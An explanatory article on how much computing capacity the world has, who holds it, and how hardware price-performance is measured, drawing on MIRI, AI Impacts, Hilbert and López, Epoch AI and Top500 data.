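# The Global Distribution of Computing Power and the Price-Performance of Computer Hardware

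## What do computing capacity and price-performance mean?

Computing capacity is how much calculation a machine, or all the machines of a company, a country or the world, can do in a given time. Price-performance is how much of that capacity a dollar buys; the term also covers bytes of memory and storage per dollar. Both have risen enormously since the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and people who forecast the progress of AI, or want to regulate it, use estimates of both. The estimates are hard to compare because similar-looking figures often measure different things.

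In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, hired the researcher Vipul Naik to find out where the world's computers were. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, published the results that February in a post titled *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)*, which opens with three questions. How quickly could a large government or corporation upgrade its computing capacity to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) or the emulation of a human brain? If a government saw such a project as a threat, how much computation could it restrict, and how fast? How much extra computing could a government, or the operator of a network of hijacked computers, get immediately by running existing machines near full capacity?

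The survey was a rough first pass, and Naik (2014) warned that nobody had independently checked his notes. But the questions are still useful, partly because no single total can answer all of them. A rapid build-up depends on how many new machines factories can make. Restriction depends on where machines are and who controls them. Idle capacity is the difference between how much computing machines could do and how much they are doing.

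### Units, and why precision matters

Older surveys count instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary command to a processor, such as adding two integers, fetching a number from memory, or jumping to another part of the program. The unit works tolerably for comparing similar machines but badly for comparing different ones, because one processor may need four instructions for work that another does in one.

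Scientific computing and AI consist mostly of arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, so specialists count that arithmetic directly. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of such numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of them a processor completes per second. A teraFLOP/s is a trillion per second. (FLOP without the "/s" is an amount of work rather than a speed.)

A FLOP/s figure means little without the numerical precision, the number of bits the processor uses for each number. Sixty-four bits hold about 16 significant decimal digits, 32 bits about seven and 16 bits about three. Many physical simulations need 64, because rounding errors pile up over millions of steps, whereas neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers. Coarser numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI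 chips* (2026), halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. (Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.)

The specifications of one chip, the H100, show how much this matters. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, began shipping it in late 2022. The speeds below come from Nvidia's published specifications and a fuller list by the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood.

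| Number format | Rated speed (teraFLOP/s) | Rated speed with sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose circuits | 34 | none |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | none |
| 32-bit | 67 | none |
| TF32, matrix circuits | 495 | 989 |
| 16-bit, general-purpose circuits | 134 | none |
| 16-bit, matrix circuits | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit, matrix circuits | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The matrix circuits only multiply and add blocks of numbers, which is most of what a neural network requires. The sparsity column assumes that half the numbers in the network are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Developers often cannot arrange that, so careful analysts use the "dense" figures in the middle column. For the AI formats, Nvidia's table gives only the sparse figures, marked with an asterisk. The chip's highest figure is 116 times its lowest. Even the term "single precision" can mislead.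 It normally means 32-bit, but the petaFLOP/s (a thousand teraFLOP/s) of single precision that Nvidia advertises for the H100 is the sparse TF32 speed, and TF32 keeps about as many digits as a 16-bit format.

To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. The rule, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* sets it out, is:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's)

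For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Nvidia shipped about 148,000 of its older A100 chips in the first quarter of 2022. Each has 0.32 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they count as about 47,000 H100-equivalents. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million.

Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now widely use that precision, and argues that the choice seldom matters because speed usually scales inversely with bit width. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is an exception. Nvidia rates one Rubin chip at 17,500 teraFLOP/s for dense 8-bit arithmetic but only 4,000 at 16 bits, which makes it equivalent to nearly nine H100s at 8 bits and four at 16 bits. At 64 bits, it runs at 33 teraFLOP/s and is equivalent to about one H100. As Rubin sales grow, 8-bit totals will therefore grow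 faster than 16-bit totals such as those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

All of these are theoretical speeds. A chip computes more slowly when it has to wait for data from memory or neighbouring chips, and FLOP/s does not reflect improvements in memory and networking. In November 2026, Jason Li reported in Epoch AI's *AI chips* series that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore understate the growth in capacity to run agents.

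### What exists, what is new and who controls it

Installed capacity is the amount of computing all existing machines could do at full speed, though most of them rarely run that fast. An office computer that runs at full speed for two hours a day and sits idle the rest of the time uses a twelfth of its capacity, so running it around the clock would produce twelve times as much computation. Usage varies by type of machine. According to the figures MIRI used, supercomputers made up 0.03% of installed general-purpose capacity in 2007 but 4% of the capacity in use. Some idle machines are also unsuitable for other work, since MIRI pointed out that chips built for a single application are of little help with anything else.

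Computing capacity can also be measured as a stock or a flow. The stock of AI chips, counted as everything sold to date, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The flow is what factories add in a given period, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that pace for long enough, the stock grows at the same pace. The stock would then have been 1/2.5, or 40%, of its present level a year ago and 16% two years ago. Chips from the last two years would make up 84% of all those ever sold, which is why Epoch AI can leave retired chips in its totals without much error.

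Additions that grow 2.5-fold a year double every nine months. Pilz and colleagues also report a doubling every nine months, but for the performance of individual AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025.

A chip that has been sold may not be running yet. Epoch AI mostly counts chips when the vendor records the revenue, and the vendor may have sold them to a company that assembles servers. Installation can then take weeks or months more.

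It is even harder to say who has a chip, because its location, owner and user can differ. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as its user. A count by location credits the chips there to the United States, a count by ownership to SpaceXAI, and a count by access to Anthropic. Epoch AI keeps a separate dataset for each kind of count. It estimates location from customs records and domestic production. *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, wherever its buildings are. *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic can use more than they own because they rent most of their computing power, while Google DeepMind cannot use much of what its parent company owns because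 Google rents it out or needs it for other products.

Estimates for countries also need to distinguish between the chips in a country and the computing power that people and companies there use. Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips smugglers have brought into China counts chips that physically crossed the border and leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. A government that wants to restrict computation can seize machines on its own soil and regulate companies based there, but it has to identify renters before it can cut them off.

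### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is performance divided by price, measured in FLOP/s per dollar for a processor and bytes per dollar for memory or storage. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100). The H100 cost about six times as much, but it performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

The H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and delivers seventeen times the performance per dollar, which implies that it is about a hundred times as fast. That ratio holds only when the H100 runs at 8 bits and the P100 at 16. The P100 reaches about 19 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits and has no faster 8-bit mode. When both chips use 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is only about fifty times as fast, and the gain in performance per dollar is closer to nine times than seventeen. Buyers whose software works well at 8 bits get the full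 seventeenfold gain.

Adjusting for inflation, by contrast, increases the measured gain. Analysts use a general price index to convert old prices into constant dollars, which have the purchasing power of a dollar in a chosen year. US consumer prices rose by about 22% between 2016 and 2022, so the P100 cost nearly $7,000 in 2022 dollars, and the seventeenfold gain becomes roughly twenty-onefold. The correction is modest over six years but exceeds a factor of fifteen over the eighty years since the first electronic computers.

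Price-performance also depends on which price is used. You and colleagues use the purchase price of the chip alone, not adjusted for inflation, and exclude servers and buildings. They cite one estimate that a complete server with eight H100s sells for about 38% more than the eight chips. They also report that Amazon pays roughly $4,000 for each of its Trainium2 chips, which have about two-thirds of the H100's rated speed, while an H100 sells for over $20,000. At these prices and rated speeds, Trainium2 offers more than three times the FLOP/s per dollar. But Amazon owns the firm that designs Trainium2, so the $4,000 is close to a production cost, whereas the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

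### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity that grows by a constant fraction *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large after *T* years. Setting that equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

| Growth per year | Yearly multiple | Calculation | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
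| 20% | 1.2 | 0.693 / 0.182 | 3.8 years | 6-fold |
| 49% | 1.49 | 0.693 / 0.399 | 1.7 years (21 months) | 54-fold |
| 150% | 2.5 | 0.693 / 0.916 | 0.76 years (9 months) | 9,500-fold |

Growth of 150% a year means multiplying by 2.5, not 1.5. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a passable estimate of the doubling time in years at 20%, but at 150% it gives under six months instead of nine. A falling price has to be converted to a growth rate before it goes into the formula. If the price of a unit of computation falls by 33% a year, a dollar buys 1/0.67 times as much each year, which is growth of 49%.

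On a linear axis, exponential growth looks flat for years and then rises steeply, so readers cannot judge by eye whether the growth rate has changed. A logarithmic axis spaces values by ratio, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. If *y* = *y*₀(1 + *g*)^*t*, then log *y* = log *y*₀ + *t* log(1 + *g*), so constant percentage growth plots as a straight line with slope log(1 + *g*). A bend in the line means that the growth rate has changed. However, a logarithmic axis also makes large errors look small. On a chart spanning fifteen powers of ten, an error of a factor of two is barely visible.

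### Moore's law

The best-known trend line of this kind began as a claim about cost. Gordon Moore, head of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the claim in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but that with too many, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This component count, the "complexity for minimum component costs," had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He drew the line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page.

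Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the trend down into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together made 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer circuits that wasted less space. Moore saw room for only another factor of four from such improvements, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. His 1975 line tracked the most complex chips on the market, although the 1965 line had tracked the cheapest size of chip, and he did not mention the change.

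Intel's *Press Kit* now defines Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Moore said he never stated the popular 18-month version, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* page. That version comes from David House, an Intel executive who was forecasting performance rather than transistor counts. Mollick (2006) found the law's record hard to reconcile with its reputation as a consistent measure.

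For decades the confusion did little harm, since smaller transistors also switched faster and cost less. Clock speeds stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, and the three measures have since changed at different rates. A Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, compared with the H100's 80 billion. That is about two doublings in four years, which matches Moore's law, though Nvidia achieved it by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. Yet 64-bit speed has not changed, while 8-bit speed has risen almost ninefold, because Nvidia's designers used the extra transistors for AI arithmetic. The H100 has about five times as many transistors as the P100 and sold for about six times the price, so a dollar bought hardly any more transistors in 2022 than in 2016, even though it bought at least nine times as much 16-bit computation.

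## How much computing capacity does the world have, and in what machines?

The most thorough count of the world's computers ends in 2007. Later estimates extrapolate from it, infer capacity from hardware spending, or cover only AI chips. The AI chip counts rest on much better evidence than the others, but they leave out the phones, PCs and game consoles that held nearly all general-purpose capacity in 2007.

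### The inventory of 1986 to 2007

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated the world's computing capacity in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011) and explained their methods in more detail in 2012. They sorted the technologies that store, transmit and process information into 60 categories, from pocket calculators and videotape to supercomputers. For each kind of computer, they multiplied their estimates of how many machines existed in a given year and how many instructions per second a typical one could execute, then added up the results. They measured storage in bytes, assuming that all files were compressed as tightly as possible.

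They kept general-purpose computers, which run whatever program the owner loads, apart from application-specific chips such as graphics processors and the controllers in household appliances. According to the passages quoted in AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, the two groups together could execute 730 trillion instructions per second in 1986 and 196 quintillion (1.96 × 10^20) in 2007, which is about 270,000 times as many. Naik collected the growth rates from the 2011 paper:

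| Capacity | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time | Level in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 58% | 18 months | 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second |
| Application-specific computing | 83% | 14 months | about 1.9 × 10^20 instructions per second |
| Storage | 23% | 40 months | 2.9 × 10^20 bytes |

Growth varied around these averages. General-purpose computing capacity grew fastest around 1998, at more than 80% a year, and growth in storage capacity slowed to 18% in the late 1990s before recovering to 26%. Because application-specific capacity grew faster, the general-purpose share of all computing capacity fell from 40% to 3%.

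The 2012 paper gives slightly higher rates, 61% and 86%, which fit the totals better. Forty per cent of the 1986 total is about 290 trillion instructions per second, and reaching 6.4 quintillion from there in 21 years requires growth of 61% a year. The three-point difference matters over that period because 58% a year compounds to a 15,000-fold increase and 61% to a 22,000-fold increase.

General-purpose capacity in 2007 was mostly in people's homes and offices. Naik's notes give two breakdowns, one of what the machines could do and one of what they actually did:

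| Type of machine | Share of installed capacity | Share of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|
| PCs, including laptops | 66% | 52% |
| Game consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and handheld organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.03% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.3% | 0% |

The supercomputer row cannot be right as it stands. Naik also reports that PCs used 6% to 9% of their capacity. PCs made up two-thirds of installed capacity, so at 6% they would have used 4% of the world total. That was 52% of all the work being done, so all machines together were using about 7.6% of installed capacity. Supercomputers did 4% of that work, which would have taken 0.3% of installed capacity, ten times the share the table gives them. Naik may have swapped the figures for supercomputers and calculators. With 0.3% of installed capacity, supercomputers would have been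 almost fully used, as their owners prefer, but still a tiny part of the total.

Storage had a similar pattern. PC hard disks held 42% of the world's capacity in 2007, DVDs and Blu-ray discs 21%, digital tape 11%, and the hard disks of servers and mainframes only 8%.

### Extrapolating to 2014 and 2015

Naik guessed that the world's computers were performing 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP/s in 2014. He started from the 2007 figure of 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, estimated that seven years of growth had multiplied it by 15 to 50, and then allowed for application-specific chips and considerable uncertainty. He thought the computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity, though the energy costs would be prohibitive.

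The second range is a hundred times the first, to allow for idle machines. Naik had read the 6.4 × 10^18 as work actually done, but it was already a capacity (3% of the 196 quintillion that all machines could execute). He therefore seems to have allowed for idle time twice. If both groups of machines had kept growing at the 2011 paper's rates, their combined capacity in 2014 would have been about 1.3 × 10^22 instructions per second, near the bottom of his range.

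AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, argued that even Naik's lower figure of 10^22 FLOP/s was too high, because the world could not have paid for that much hardware. The cheapest hardware it knew of in April 2015 was graphics processors (GPUs), at about $3 per gigaFLOP/s (a billion FLOP/s). If hardware lasts three years, each gigaFLOP/s costs $1 a year to maintain. Naik's lower figure is 10^13 gigaFLOP/s, so it would have cost $10 trillion a year, or 13% of the gross world product of about $80 trillion. The upper figure is a hundred times larger and would have cost 1,300% of gross world product.

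AI Impacts then ran the calculation in the other direction:

1. The world spent somewhere between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on computer hardware in 2015. The range is wide because market researchers disagree about what to include.
2. At $3 per gigaFLOP/s, that money buys 1 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s.
3. Three years of such purchases add up to 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21.
4. Earlier purchases were probably smaller and plenty of hardware is not the cheapest available, so the bottom of the range could be up to four times lower.
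5. Hilbert and López had already found 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007, and the total had probably not shrunk, so the bottom goes back up to 2 × 10^20.

That left a range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the end of 2015, treating an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation. This range implies that capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, after growing by about 80% a year for two decades. AI Impacts found such a sharp slowdown surprising and did not know the cause. The same test gives no reason to reject the 2007 figure instead, because at 2007 prices Hilbert and López's computers were worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5% of gross world product.

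The weak point in the argument is the price of $3 per gigaFLOP/s, because AI Impacts doesn't state the numerical precision it applies to. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 980, a gaming card that went on sale in September 2014 for $549, had a peak speed of about 4,600 gigaFLOP/s at 32 bits but only 144 at 64 bits. A gigaFLOP/s cost about $0.12 at 32 bits and $3.80 at 64. At the 32-bit price, Naik's lower figure would cost $400 billion a year, or 0.5% of gross world product. The objection no longer rules that figure out, but it is still hard to believe because Nvidia's total revenue in 2014 was under $5 billion. His upper figure would cost half of gross world product and remains impossible.

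The AI Impacts page now opens with a warning that it is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. It refers readers to a later analysis that covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs. This narrower scope excludes phones and office computers but allows much better evidence.

### How Epoch AI counts AI chips

Chipmakers rarely disclose how many AI chips they sell, but publicly listed ones must publish their revenue, so You et al. start their estimates from revenue. The quarter that ended in January 2025 illustrates their calculation for Nvidia.

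1. They take Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing, which the company reports separately from its networking equipment, and remove a few per cent for software and cloud services.
2. They divide the revenue among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. In this quarter it reported $11 billion of sales of Blackwell, its newest generation at the time.
3. They divide each model's revenue by its average price, which they piece together from press reports and analysts. For the B200, the main Blackwell chip at that point, they use $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000, $11 billion pays for about 297,000 chips.
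4. They convert chips into H100-equivalents. A B200 has 2.53 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the quarter's Blackwell sales come to about 750,000 H100-equivalents.
5. They repeat the calculation many times with prices and revenue shares drawn at random from plausible ranges, and report the median and the interval that contains 90% of the results.

Nvidia's quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, so You and colleagues spread each quarter's sales evenly over its three months. Two months of the quarter ending in January 2025 fell in 2024, which would put about 198,000 of the chips in that year. Epoch AI lists 201,000 B200s for the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000.

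Nvidia has since disclosed shipment figures that can be used to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped four million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells outside China. He gave the Blackwell figure as six million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. You et al. had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Their Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, but their Hopper estimate is too high, so their total in H100-equivalents is only about 7% below Huang's.

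The figures agree well, but the Hopper estimate is less independent of Huang's disclosure than it looks. In January 2026 You and colleagues found a bug that had made their program use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed their estimate of Hopper chips above the number Huang had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, and the total returned almost to where it had been. Huang's figures of $100 billion and four million chips imply an average price of $25,000 per chip, while the revenue that You and colleagues assign to Hopper implies about $30,000. They list possible reasons for the difference, such as rounding and the sale of complete servers, but do not settle on one.

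The method is weaker when companies disclose less. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the detailed design and the manufacturing orders. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of revenue from these products. After subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, You and colleagues conclude that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion. They need a price per chip to convert this spending into a number of chips. TPUs have no list price, so they estimate one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and assembly. A TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make. If Broadcom keeps about 60% of the sale price as gross profit, Google pays $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or about $12,500, and the full simulation gives a median of $12,000. One research firm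 estimates $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

Estimates of computing capacity depend as much on the mix of chip models as on their price. When You and colleagues revised their assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how fast Google moved to newer TPUs, their estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but their estimate of total computing capacity rose by 36%.

For AMD, You and colleagues again divide revenue by price, starting from the company's statement that its AI chips earned more than $5 billion in 2024. They have no revenue figure for Amazon's chips, so they start from two data-centre campuses that they know hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them. They judge from several indirect clues that this is about half of all Trainium2s, and estimate a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of two to three million. For Huawei they rely on outside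 analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. You and colleagues use the highest estimate, mainly because the firm that produced it publishes the most detail.

Epoch AI thinks the true figure for most entries in the dataset could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than its estimate. The dataset covers only these five designers, and it excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming cards, which some people use for AI.

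A different approach is to find the data centres and work out what is in them, partly from satellite images. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. That share is too small to check the world total, and the 44% figure depends on that total.

### The totals so far

Epoch AI's first total for the world's AI computing capacity, dated 8 January 2026, was more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI pointed out that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, about twice New York City's average consumption. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at roughly 20 million.

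The January and May figures both describe chips sold by the end of 2025, so the difference of five million H100-equivalents is not evidence that the world added that much capacity between those months. The January figure used Nvidia data that ended in October, and it came before Epoch AI raised its TPU estimates. Epoch AI's later figures are about 16 million H100-equivalents for the end of September 2025 and 20 million for the end of December.

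Twenty million H100-equivalents provide about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s of dense 8-bit arithmetic. At 32 bits, 20 million H100s would reach only 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is within the range AI Impacts estimated in 2015 for all the world's computing hardware, including phones and PCs. The 8-bit figure is at least 26 times the 2015 estimate, but that comparison is meaningless because the precisions differ.

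The stock has grown a great deal since December 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to two million H100s and double the capacity it shipped the quarter before. Two extrapolations suggest that about 40 million H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess for the world total at the end of September 2026. If quarterly sales grew at 2.5 times a year from about four million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, they added another 19 million by the end of September, for a total of 39 million. If total capacity instead grew from 16 million in September 2025 at the 2.6-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported in November, the total is 42 million. Epoch AI's own count may turn out differently.

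These machines also have different owners from those of 2007, when consumer devices accounted for 97% of general-purpose computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States.

### Why there are two growth rates

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for computing capacity, both fitted to quarterly chip sales but over different periods. The capacity sold each quarter has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI introduces the first rate as growth in "total available computing capacity", but it describes sales, not the total stock of chips.

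Sales grew far faster in 2023 than before or since. ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, the H100 had just gone on sale, and quarterly additions rose roughly sixfold in a year, according to Epoch AI. A trend line that starts in 2022 shows faster growth than one that starts in 2024 because it includes that surge. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year (the cube root of 6 × 2.5 × 2.5).

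The same slowdown shows up when the entries in Epoch AI's dataset are added together for the third quarter of each year:

| Third quarter of | H100-equivalents sold, all designers tracked | Nvidia only | Nvidia's growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | 74,000 | |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 343,000 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 832,000 | 2.4-fold |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.37 million | 2.9-fold |

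The Nvidia column shows growth more reliably than the total, because the dataset includes Google only from late 2022 and the other three designers only from 2024. Adding them partway through overstates the total's growth, though Epoch AI thinks the effect on its 3.3-fold estimate is minimal.

The more recent rate, 2.5-fold a year, is the better starting point for forecasting. Over three years it would multiply sales by 16, compared with 36 at 3.3-fold a year. Even 2.5 may now be too high, because Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips begin to appear in its revenue. Starting earlier also lowers the average. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia and measures the installed stock, shows growth of about 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

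### Phones, PCs and idle machines

Nobody seems to have repeated Hilbert and López's inventory for today's consumer devices. AI Impacts knew of no recent, plausible estimate of the world's total hardware when it made its own, and Epoch AI does not count phones, PCs or consoles. As a rough illustration, if people own four billion such devices and each averages half a teraFLOP/s at 32 bits, together they reach 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is somewhat more than the 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s of 20 million H100s at the same precision. At 8 bits the AI chips would have far more capacity, though this estimate ignores the circuits for low-precision AI arithmetic in many recent phones and laptops. Consumer devices could therefore still hold a large share of the world's computing capacity, but whether they hold more than the AI chips depends on the precision and on the speed of the average device, which is a guess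 here.

Most of that capacity is probably idle, but the evidence is old. The 2007 figures imply that general-purpose computers used only 8% to 11% of their capacity, and PCs 6% to 9%. Naik also cites the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who put the figure for home computers at 0.1% to 1%. The two estimates differ at least sixfold, but both imply that more than 90% of PC capacity went unused.

Folding@home, the largest network of volunteers' idle computers in Naik's notes, reached 18 petaFLOP/s. This was about half the speed of Tianhe-2 in China, the fastest supercomputer of the time, and less than 0.01% of AI Impacts' lowest estimate of world capacity for 2015.

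Some AI chips are idle because they have not been installed yet. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks.

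Owners have little trouble finding work for their chips once they are running. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* reports that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A government or company that suddenly wanted a large amount of AI computing power would probably have to outbid or displace existing users.

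## Which countries hold the world's computing capacity?

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, and China has between a tenth and a sixth, depending on how analysts count it. Analysts made these estimates in two ways, by searching for individual supercomputers and by tracking chips through customs, and the results roughly agree. The evidence for Europe, Japan, India, the Gulf and Southeast Asia is much patchier, and nobody seems to have a current breakdown by country that includes phones and PCs.

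### Household computers and the Top500

When consumer devices held nearly all general-purpose capacity, a country's share depended mostly on its population and how many people could afford a PC. Martin Hilbert, who had helped compile the 2007 inventory, studied the distribution from 1986 to 2010 in *Technological Information Inequality as an Incessantly Moving Target* (2014). Earlier research on the digital divide had mostly counted subscriptions, which treats a slow connection and a fast one as equal. Hilbert instead estimated capacity in bits stored, bits transmitted per second and instructions executed per second. He found that inequality between and within countries first grew, and had only just begun to shrink by the end of the period. New kinds of machine tend to reach rich countries first, so a narrowing gap can widen again.

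A country's rank also depends on which kind of capacity is measured. In a 2016 paper, *The Bad News Is That the Digital Access Divide Is Here to Stay*, Hilbert found that China overtook the United States in installed bandwidth in 2011. By 2014 China had 29% of the world total, compared with 13% for the United States. Bandwidth mostly reflects how many people have fast connections, so these shares are a poor guide to which country could do the most computation.

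The longest-running record of supercomputers is the Top500 list, which has ranked the 500 fastest known machines twice a year since June 1993. It ranks them by how quickly they solve a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. On the first list, the United States had 45% of the machines and Japan had 22%.

Which country leads can depend on whether you count machines or add up their speeds. In November 2019, China had 45% of the machines on the list, nearly twice as many as the United States. But the Chinese machines were slower on average and supplied about 32% of the combined speed, while the American ones supplied more than 37%. A few very fast machines can account for much of the combined speed. In November 2024, three machines at American national laboratories (El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora) supplied 4.1 of the list's 11.7 exaFLOP/s, or 35%. An exaFLOP/s is a million teraFLOP/s.

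Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, used the lists from 1995 to 2024 to measure inequality between countries. Their measure is the mean log deviation:

MLD = (1/*N*) × Σ ln(*m* / *x*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of countries, *x*ᵢ is the capacity of country *i*, and *m* is the average capacity. If all countries have the same capacity, every logarithm is zero and so is the result. If one of two countries has nine units and the other has one, the average is five and the result is (ln(5/9) + ln(5/1)) / 2, or about 0.51. Bianchini and colleagues found that capacity was concentrated in a few countries, with very little in emerging economies. Because zero has no logarithm, the formula in its plain form leaves out every country without a machine on the list, which is most countries, and in that respect it understates the divide.

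A bigger problem with using the list as a guide to the 2020s is that owners choose whether to enter their machines. Chinese operators have not entered their fastest recent ones, so part of the fall in China's share since 2019 reflects reduced disclosure. Companies with large AI clusters also rarely enter, because they would have to interrupt paying work to run a 64-bit test that has little to do with AI.

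### Finding AI supercomputers one by one

Pilz and colleagues built their dataset because no public list covered AI machines properly. They define an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on a single campus with at least 1% of the performance of the world's fastest such system when it started up. They searched news reports, company announcements and the Top500, and found 501 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and another 225 from before 2019. After removing planned machines, doubtful reports and possible duplicates, they based the country shares on 470 systems.

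The moving threshold can exclude computing capacity in smaller countries. The leading system in March 2025, Colossus, had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, so a new system needed about 2,000 of them to qualify. If a country had a dozen new university clusters of 500 H100s each, none of its 6,000 chips would have appeared in the dataset.

At 16 bits, the United States had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The totals for the three largest holders, counting the European Union as one, were:

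| | 16-bit FLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.1 × 10^20 | 850,000 |
| China | 1.9 × 10^20 | 110,000 |
| European Union | 5.6 × 10^19 | 50,000 |

The United States has 4.8 times China's capacity in the first column and 7.7 times in the second. The paper's text gives the ratio as "almost 9 times", which matches neither column. The columns differ because Pilz and colleagues calculate H100-equivalents by taking each chip's speed at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, and dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed. A chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16 therefore counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. China's systems have as much 16-bit speed as 190,000 H100s but count as only 110,000 H100-equivalents, so many of their chips probably lack a fast 8-bit mode. China's share of the dataset in H100-equivalents is at most 11%, rather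 than 15%.

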